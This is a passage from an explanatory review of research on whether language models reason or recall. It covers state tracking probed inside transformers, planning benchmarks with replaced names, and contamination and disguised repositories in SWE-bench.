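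A model using the tree method obtains parity only as part of the full order, so its accuracy on both should fail at the same sequence length. A parity-first model computes parity separately, so parity may stay accurate at lengths where the full order fails. Li and colleagues found both patterns. In one group of models, parity and the full order failed at the same length, and in the other, parity stayed accurate for longer. The tree models also generally handled longer sequences.

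A small gap would not be evidence that a model computes parity separately. A correct order always has the correct parity, and with three objects, two of the five wrong orders do too. A tree model that got 95% of the orders right and made random errors would therefore get the parity right 97% of the time. The tree models' cutoffs could still coincide because their accuracy fell so abruptly.

A side experiment shows that a shorter test could easily have missed the difference. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 moves of each sequence, then on the first 25, then 50, and finally all 100. After the 25-move stage, all five models had perfect accuracy on 25-move sequences. On 50 moves, the models that were learning the tree method still succeeded, while the parity-first models failed.

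Progress during training also shows which method a model uses. Parity-first models learned to predict parity over all 100 moves before they could predict the full order, while tree models improved at both together.

### Looking inside

Probing tests what information a model's internal activity contains. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, records the numbers one of its layers produces, and trains a simple classifier to predict some fact from them. If the classifier succeeds on new sequences, the layer contains that fact in an accessible form. Classifiers could predict parity from early layers onwards in the parity-first models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the tree models. In both groups, accuracy on the full order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected of a tree that doubles its reach at every layer.

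A layer may contain information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also used activation patching:

1. Run the model on a sequence of moves and save its internal activity.
2. Change the first move, so that the correct final order changes, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, overwrite the activity at one layer, from the first move up to some later position, with the saved values.
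4. Measure how far the answer returns to the original one.

The measure is

restoration = (patched − changed) / (original − changed),

where each term is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the new one in that run. A value of 0 means that the saved values had no effect, and 1 means that they fully restored the original answer.

In the tree models, the stretch that had to be overwritten grew exponentially with depth, because each layer carried the effect of the first move further along the sequence. The parity-first models behaved the same way if the old and new first moves had the same parity. If the parities differed, overwriting part of the sequence in the middle layers restored the other information about the original order but left the wrong parity, which the early layers had already passed to the final position.

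Attention heads, the components that determine which earlier positions a model draws on, also differed between the two kinds of model. In a parity-first model for three objects, one early head attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones at about 90% of sequence lengths. In the comparable tree model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

Probing and patching always assigned a model to the same group, and its behaviour on long sequences matched that group. Because of this agreement, Li and colleagues classified the models by behaviour alone, after 10,000 training steps, when they counted how often each architecture learned each method. The counts therefore depend on the behavioural test and do not confirm it independently.

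Li and colleagues warn that these patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the corresponding methods. A model that shows the tree method's patterns might be doing something else that nobody has described. The experiment does rule out the step-by-step method, as well as computing the whole answer in a few layers regardless of length, which is possible in theory for three objects. The real mechanism is probably messier than either of the two idealised methods.

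### Does internal evidence identify one mechanism?

Evidence from inside a network can fit more than one explanation, just as a benchmark score can. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations of how each one worked. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits, or subsets of its neurons and connections, that each computed the function perfectly on its own. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical operations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

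Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem.

An analysis with enough freedom can find an algorithm even in a network that cannot do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. In an experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who received an object in a sentence to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear translations avoids this but may miss information that a network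 stores in a more complicated form. Li and colleagues' classifiers were linear, which limits the danger of a false match in their case.

The choice of intervention also affects what a test can show. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so they apparently carried no information about the particular city. Li and colleagues' main patching test copied values from a closely matched sequence, which is a better guide to content than setting neurons to zero.

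*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an explanation depends on the analyst. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings to one model, GPT-2 small, on one sentence-completion task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arose and how widely it was spread. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of equal size pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits contained some real information, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion.

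Other researchers reply that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words from rare to common. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

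Mahale considered this reply but found that it did not fit the GPT-2 circuits, whose behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance. The two results are still compatible, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method of analysis fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's result also comes from a single model and task.

Rival explanations can also be parts of a better one. Two papers studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed that they sort rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move a given object to a given place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found a structure that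 both earlier papers missed and that explains much of what each observed.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network in less time than trying every input would take. Their own explanation let them prove at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the explanation based on sets gave no guarantee for any of them. They also repeated the interventions behind the sets explanation on a network where they knew that explanation was false, and the results still supported it. They conclude that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one.

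Under some conditions, a network's internals also have a definite interpretation. Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that if a network's representation has at least as many dimensions as there are underlying variables in the data, the best representations are linear in those variables. This generally fails with fewer dimensions. Nobody can yet easily check such conditions in a large language model.

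These findings count against any claim to have found the exact mechanism in Li and colleagues' models. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that some of the models compute parity separately and others do not, because the competing explanations predicted different results in advance and three kinds of test with different weaknesses led to the same conclusion.

### Larger models and agents

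Li and colleagues' models had to answer without writing out any working. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects this way for move sequences of every length. The tree method, for example, needs ten layers for 1,000 moves and another layer each time the number of moves doubles. Written reasoning removes this limit because a model can note the order after each move and read it back. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially with written reasoning, while older models often started correctly but failed at later steps.

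In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters correctly combined two rearrangements of five items in 96 of 100 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, but in only 3 of 100 when it didn't. Without written reasoning, it usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer.

Lee also gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone, while four other models solved none. Sonnet wrote about 30 tokens per swap whether the document had 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps. This is consistent with writing out each step, the kind of method that Li and colleagues' models could not carry out within their layers, but the token count doesn't prove it.

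Lee then asked models only to list the swaps and had an ordinary program apply them. With this method, all seven models tested both ways at 1,000 swaps solved every document. This suggests that the earlier failures came from combining the swaps, not from reading them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models listed the swaps from 50-line sections and never had to process the whole document at once.

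Frontier models do worse on StateBench, a benchmark introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Its problems update a set of variables up to 64,000 times. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well when each update simply gave a variable a new value. When updates added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, all four fell to chance level at input lengths between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

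These results do not contradict Lee's, since the tasks, lengths and settings differ. Wording alone can make a large difference. On StateBench, smaller open models did much better when problems were written in the style of a familiar long-text benchmark than when the same problems were written as changes to spreadsheet cells. A failure in one format therefore does not show that a model lacks the underlying skill.

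The harder kind of tracking also seems to matter for ordinary programming. The StateBench paper examined Python functions from another benchmark and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Many functions had very high counts, as StateBench's harder problems do. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote rearrangement problems as code that occasionally prints its variables. Transformers still failed to learn the task, but some recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read, succeeded.

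There is less evidence about agents at work, whose records are rarely lists of numbered swaps. Lee adapted a four-billion-parameter model to read 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers. Its output matched the recorded value 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that used only how often each value occurred.

An agent can also keep the current state in a file or calculate it with a program, so the final state can be correct without any tracking inside the model. To use the parity test on an agent, a tester would have to remove those aids and mix odd and even moves. Lee's documents would not work because every move in them is a swap, so the number of lines gives the parity.

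## Planning: problems whose names have been replaced

An agent that keeps track of its situation must still choose actions that lead to its goal. A language model that produces a correct plan may have worked it out from the rules of the task, or it may have recalled how people usually solve that kind of puzzle, since its training data contain many well-known puzzles with their solutions. Researchers try to separate these explanations by replacing every meaningful name in a task with a random string. The rules stay the same, so a model that works from them should still succeed, while one that relies on familiar words should fail.

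### A planning task and its disguise

A formal planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of facts true at one moment. Each action has conditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's conditions met before it happens. A program called a validator can check a plan by carrying out the actions one at a time.

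In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand moves blocks between towers on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack a block on another block. To pick up block A, the hand must be empty, and A must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds A, and those three facts are false.

Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. This plan works:

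1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on C.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on A.

A common disguise replaces "pick up" with "attack", "unstack" with "feast", and "the hand is empty" with "harmony". Attacking A then requires harmony and ends it. Classical planners, programs that search for plans using only the formal rules, do equally well with either set of names. Drew McDermott brought disguised tasks into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on particular puzzles.

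In the first tests of this kind, language models solved almost no tasks once the names were replaced, and researchers attributed the models' earlier successes to pattern matching. In *PlanBench* (2022), InstructGPT solved 14 of 600 Blocksworld tasks with misleading names and 6 with random ones. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 with normal names, 1 with misleading names and none with random ones.

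### 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave the test to much stronger models. They took eight domains (kinds of task with their own rules) from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each to limit contamination. Besides Blocksworld, the domains included pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), running an elevator (Miconic), delivering packages (Transport) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack). The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some tasks had plans of more than 1,000 steps.

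Each model received the rules and the task in a formal language, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not run a planner. A validator checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gibibytes of memory for each task.

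| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with replaced names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

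Replacing the names reveals differences between two pairs of systems that perform similarly with normal names. GPT-5 and LAMA are practically tied at first, but GPT-5 solves 53 fewer tasks when the names are replaced, while LAMA solves just as many. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also start with similar scores, but Gemini solves 49 more tasks than DeepSeek-R1 when the names are replaced.

GPT-4.1's few successes apparently depended on the original names. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly managed without them, solving almost as many renamed tasks as the best classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the names still help the strongest models but that these models can also solve tasks without them. The planners still need far less computation, typically seconds on one processor core.

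### What a drop can mean

By contrast, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the remaining drops as confirmation that progress rests on "world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search". This goes further than the evidence. A drop shows that the names helped with some tasks, but not how a model solved the others. A drop could also have causes other than lost recall.

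New names can mislead a model. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the open model QwQ-32B 300 four-block puzzles under 20 renamings. It solved 96% with the normal names, but between 5% and 65% with the new ones. It did worst when the new words had a coherent meaning of their own, such as gardening terms or pairs like "open" and "close", and better with an incoherent mix of mystical terms. If lost recall were the only cause of the drop, the choice of replacement words should matter much less.

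A model may also struggle to interpret the names and plan at the same time. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to choose names that make other models fail. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of their Blocksworld tasks with normal names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the trained model's names. When they asked it to guess each name's ordinary meaning, it recovered most of them and then planned well using its own translation. Older models gained less from such help. GPT-4 solved only 10% of disguised Blocksworld tasks when its instructions included the translation.

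Errors in writing out the plan may also contribute. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the actions and facts in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 27 tasks with normal names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all replaced. It attempted a plan every time, but wrote more malformed actions and more actions with unmet conditions. Some of these errors could come from miscopied strings, though 40 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

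Using the meaning of names can also help. A planner that ignores meaning is unaffected by consistent renaming, but it fails when the goal and the actions use different words for the same thing. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes household tasks with this mismatch, such as "heated" and "hot". The classical planner Fast Downward solved none of the 75 mismatched tasks. EvoPlan, which combines a language model with a map between the two vocabularies, solved 98.5% of the full set of 134 tasks.

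### Puzzles recognised by their structure

Replacing names with random strings leaves a domain's rules unchanged, so a model may still recognise it. In its written reasoning on the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Transport, Sokoban and Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern of tiles. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers (planetary exploration) or Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts). In the domains it recognised, the model could have recalled a known method and translated it into the new names. If its success depended on this, its performance should drop mainly in the domains it did not recognise.

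Corrêa and colleagues' results for each domain allow a check:

| Domain | Recognised | Normal names | Replaced names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| **Total** | **yes** | **104** | **97** | **−7** |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 | −1 |
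| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| **Total** | **no** | **141** | **134** | **−7** |

The net loss of 14 tasks splits evenly. In the four unrecognised domains, Gemini with replaced names solved slightly more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, 134 compared with 129. This counts against the idea that Gemini succeeds only by identifying a puzzle and recalling its solution.

The even split is weaker evidence that recognition makes no difference. Each model attempted each task only once, and some unexpectedly did better with replaced names. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with replaced names than with normal ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks. If changes of this size can happen by chance, a real advantage from recognition could go unnoticed. The two groups of domains also differ in many ways besides whether Gemini recognised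 them.

Kharlapenko and colleagues held the puzzles constant, and their results suggest that recognition can help a weaker model a great deal. QwQ-32B got its best result, 65%, with random strings, because it recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It solved only 29% with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", which are just as meaningless. The researchers suspect that its training data included a random-string version of the puzzle, so the strings may not have been new to the model.

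### Written reasoning as evidence

The comparison between recognised and unrecognised domains relies on what Gemini wrote while solving the tasks. A model that correctly names a disguised task as Sokoban has clearly identified the puzzle, but a model that never writes the name may still have used a familiar method without mentioning it.

The text that Corrêa and colleagues treat as the model's reasoning may also be incomplete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, note that the public interface provides only a high-level summary. A summary could leave out a passing remark that a task resembles the elevator puzzle. It is therefore fairly certain that the model recognised four of the domains, but it may also have recognised the other four, where nobody saw signs of recognition.

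The amount of reasoning is another clue to whether a model has recognised a renamed domain. QwQ-32B used about 2,000 tokens when it recognised Blocksworld behind the random strings, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical successful solutions under other renamings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on disguised tasks than on normal ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Comparing these increases domain by domain could reveal where a model recognised the domain without saying so, since it should need little extra reasoning there.

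A model's written reasoning is better evidence of how it solves a problem if changing the internal computation that accompanies the reasoning changes the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that, as QwQ-32B reasoned, its internal representation of a renamed action moved closer to its representations of the same action under other names. They took representations from late in successful attempts, averaged them over the renamings, and inserted them early in new attempts. Accuracy under the original misleading names rose from 33% to 44%.

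Under the other renamings, the gains were only one to seven percentage points, and these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of four layers. Inserting random numbers in early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the words' misleading meanings. The experiment is modest evidence that the model builds up a usable representation of the rules while it writes. QwQ's base model, which was not trained for long reasoning, showed similar changes when it read the same text, so the difference may be that the reasoning model produces the text itself.

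A model's answers to later questions are less informative about how it made a plan. Obadinma and Zhu found that DeepSeek-R1 could usually translate the replacement names in problems it had failed to solve. A tester who asked it afterwards to identify the puzzle might therefore get the right answer even if the model had not used that knowledge while planning.

### Unstacking everything first

Gemini's reasoning also indicates that it often solved Blocksworld tasks by moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This strategy solves every solvable Blocksworld task. The hand can take any tower apart because the top block is always free to move, and once all the blocks are on the table, each one is free when it is needed. The strategy takes at most four actions per block and requires no comparing of alternatives or undoing of choices.

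This strategy counts as planning if planning means producing a valid sequence of actions for a new start and goal. The model must still work out the towers from a shuffled list of facts, keep track of what has moved, and write hundreds of actions without a mistake. But the strategy makes it unnecessary to search through possible actions and their consequences, so it does not count if planning means that kind of search.

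The strategy works for any number of blocks and any names, so it is a skill much broader than a routine for particular tasks, though it is limited to Blocksworld. Success there supports the claim that Gemini can apply a general strategy to disguised rules, but is little evidence of what it would do in a domain for which it knows no such strategy.

Sokoban is closer to such a domain. Because the player can push boxes but not pull them, one push into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to look ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 of the 45 disguised Sokoban tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini did far better than the planner in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat. This suggests that Gemini is better at applying procedures than at searching.

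Miconic fits the pattern less well. An elevator can always serve its passengers one at a time, yet Gemini solved only 35 of the 45 disguised tasks, while the planner solved them all. Very long plans may be part of the reason, because a simple procedure still fails if the model loses its place after several hundred steps.

### Shortest plans

The length of a plan can show whether a model unstacked everything. Bohnet and colleagues give an example with 50 blocks in six towers, where the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Moving a block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing block 3 at the end:

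2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

A plan that unstacks everything would move the 44 blocks that are not already on the table and take 2 × 44 + 2 = 90 actions. Both plans pass a validator, but only the 22-action plan shows that the model worked out which blocks were in the way.

In the published summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro traced the two towers and cleared only those ten blocks. In larger tasks, it found shortest plans for goals involving more than 100 blocks. LAMA, a planner that can return any valid plan, failed or produced longer plans once goals involved about 25 blocks. Gemini therefore did not always unstack every block.

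It may still have followed a simple rule. In most of these tasks, no tower held more than one goal block, so the towers could be dealt with separately. Clearing only the blocks above each goal block then gives the shortest plan without any search.

Bohnet and colleagues tested this by putting two goal blocks in each tower, so that handling one could affect the other. Gemini still produced valid plans for about 58% of tasks, but the share of tasks for which it found a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. They conclude that the model had learned an efficient strategy for separate towers and fell back on a cruder one when the towers interacted. Their claim that its successful plans stay at the shortest possible length needs some caution, because it is hard to reconcile with the 21% figure.

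Gemini also used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, at all problem sizes. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that it simulates the task one step at a time. The steady rate fits a fixed procedure better than a search, which would usually need more text per step as the number of possibilities grew. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that Gemini is repeatedly applying a pattern.

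Another version of the test also disguised the puzzle's structure, describing towers as branches of a graph and moves as detaching and attaching nodes. This hides more than new names do, because the description no longer looks like a standard planning task. Gemini still found shortest plans, but began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. It had therefore not merely memorised Blocksworld's usual wording, but it could still have used a task-specific routine, since a rule for clearing branches would work as well as one for clearing towers.

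### Harder tasks and impossible ones

A test of planning can vary the difficulty of a task separately from its names. Debnath and colleagues show that testers can estimate difficulty without solving the task. They used an old method from classical planning that ignores anything actions undo and adds up the estimated number of steps needed to reach each part of the goal. In three domains, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The tasks needed at most 12 steps, so the method may be less accurate for long plans.

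A model that works from the rules should do worse as tasks get structurally harder, but not when the names in them change. Changing the names affected Qwen 2.5-72B's performance in Blocksworld, and in Logistics, another delivery domain, its success rate was close to zero at every difficulty level. So a difficulty estimate alone poorly predicted which tasks it could solve.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did worse with random names and with more blocks. It solved 97.8% of Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks under normal names, and 37.3% under random ones. It solved only 23.6% of tasks with six to 20 blocks under normal names, so normal names alone did not make it a reliable planner.

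They also gave o1-preview 100 tasks with impossible goals. The unstacking strategy doesn't help here, because the model has to notice that the goal contradicts itself or show that no sequence of actions reaches it. With normal names, o1-preview correctly called 27% of the tasks impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. With random names, it called 16% impossible and wrote full plans for 79%. It also wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable tasks with random names to be impossible.

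Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to be the most recent model with published results on problems with replaced names, although newer models are available. A rerun would be more useful if it included impossible goals, especially in domains like Sokoban, where the contradiction may not be visible in the goal itself and a model would have to rule out every possible route.

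## Retrieval: known bugs in disguised code

An agent that fixes a bug in a popular software project may have worked out the cause from the code, or it may have remembered the project or even the published fix, because training data for language models include many open-source repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and history). An agent that can diagnose bugs can also fix a company's private software, where remembering published fixes doesn't help. Researchers try to separate the two explanations by disguising the repository, much as they replace the names in planning tasks. Because the disguise itself might make the work harder, they then repeat the test on bugs too recent for the model to remember.

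### SWE-bench Verified and its contamination

Most of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset of *SWE-bench* (2023). The original benchmark pairs GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, with the code changes that resolved them. The agent does not see the tests that check its repair. OpenAI chose the subset in 2024 after having three engineers review each of 1,699 issues (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries on the public leaderboard by September 2025, the best of which had solved 76.8% of the issues (*What's in a Benchmark?*, 2026).

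In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because many of the tests were faulty. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. An agent that failed all 82 tasks could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

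The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new line of code from the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that another fix had deleted.

Faulty tests make contamination worse, because they can require details that only someone who had seen the fix would know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added the parameter around version 4.1. On such tasks, an agent that remembers the fix will outscore one that only diagnoses the bug. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same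 questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

Agents can also succeed by copying a solution they are given, which requires neither diagnosis nor memory. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found issues whose text or comments already contain the solution, including one that spells out the code for reversing an ordered set.

### A recall test without the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first measured what models remember before they see any code. Human experts split each issue into pieces and ordered them from general to specific. A model received the task's ID and the first few pieces, but no files, tests or fix. The experts compared its answer with the real fix, looking for details the prompt had not yet included. They then either revealed another piece or stopped and asked for more concrete evidence.

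They distinguished three levels of recall: the names of the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, and actual lines from the fix or its tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual lines on more than 18%.

The 18% is the stronger evidence of memory, because few people could guess the exact lines of a fix from a fragment of the issue. The 65% may partly reflect general knowledge of popular projects, since someone who knows Django well could often guess which file handles logins. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time without seeing how the repository was organised. A model that can recall a fix when prompted might not rely on it during a repair, so the recall test alone cannot explain a benchmark score.

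### Four levels of disguise

To see whether agents depend on what they remember, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that gives the agent a disguised version of each task. It has four levels, which can work separately or together:

1. **Reworded issue.** One language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that no requirement is missing.
2. **Renamed files and symbols.** New names replace the project's own names for files, classes, functions and variables. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
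3. **Reordered code.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file, wherever the order does not affect the program.
4. **Rewritten code.** The code around the bug does the same thing in a different way, and still contains the bug.

Renaming leaves the files unchanged. A translator between the agent and the repository changes the names in everything the agent reads and changes them back in every command it sends. Reordering and rewriting alter only the files that the real fix changes, because altering whole repositories would have cost too much.

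The comparison is fair only if the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on every reordered or rewritten version and kept only those where the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the two versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information. An engineer checked every reworded issue.

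### What the disguise cost

All four models used the same simple harness, with at most 250 actions per task. The disguised results are averages over three differently disguised versions of each task.

| Model | Solved normally | Solved in disguise | Change in points | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 11 → 20 |
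| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 51 → 92 |

Gemini's larger drop is not comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points and accounted for DeepSeek's whole loss. Reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points and rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points. If the models had depended on the exact wording of an issue to recall its fix, rewording should have lowered their scores more.

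The agents also took more actions when the code was disguised. Exploration, which includes moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments, made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. Editing and testing made up less than a fifth. This fits the idea that agents normally use familiar names to work out where to look. But agents also explore a lot in ordinary runs, so the large share of exploration is not surprising in itself.

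In one Django task, for example, the bug was that a method Django creates automatically to return a field's readable label was overwriting versions that programmers had written themselves. In the normal repository, the agent searched for the method's name in the folder where Django keeps its database code, found the faulty lines at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it listed the folders, searched source and test files, and built a small example to confirm what the renamed method did, reaching the same fix after 217 actions.

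That run came close to the limit of 250 actions, so some runs on disguised code may have failed because the agent ran out of actions rather than because it couldn't find the bug. This is a greater concern for DeepSeek, which averaged 100 actions on disguised code, than for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 20.

### The difference of differences

As with the renamed planning tasks, performance may drop because the disguise makes the task harder, not only because the code is less familiar. For example, `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries less clearly than `QuerySet` does, even to a reader who has never seen Django.

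Some disguises deliberately make the task harder. Li and colleagues routed a project's imports through four extra files, placed decoys near the faulty file, and moved constants into separate data files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. An agent with no memory of the project would probably struggle with these changes too, so Li and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of weak reasoning across files, not as a measure of memory.

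To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues ran a control on 110 issues that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have seen their fixes in training. If the disguise itself made bugs harder to fix, success should have fallen here too. The model solved 19 of the 110 issues (17.27%) with the full disguise and the same number without it.

The effect of lost familiarity is then a difference of differences:

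effect = (disguised − normal, old issues) − (disguised − normal, new issues)

| GPT-5.4-mini | Normal | Disguised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, old issues | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| Success, new issues | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |
| **Effect on success** | | | **−11.2 points** |
| Actions, old issues | 11.25 | 19.83 | +8.58 |
| Actions, new issues | 15.82 | 17.11 | +1.29 |
| **Effect on actions** | | | **+7.29** |

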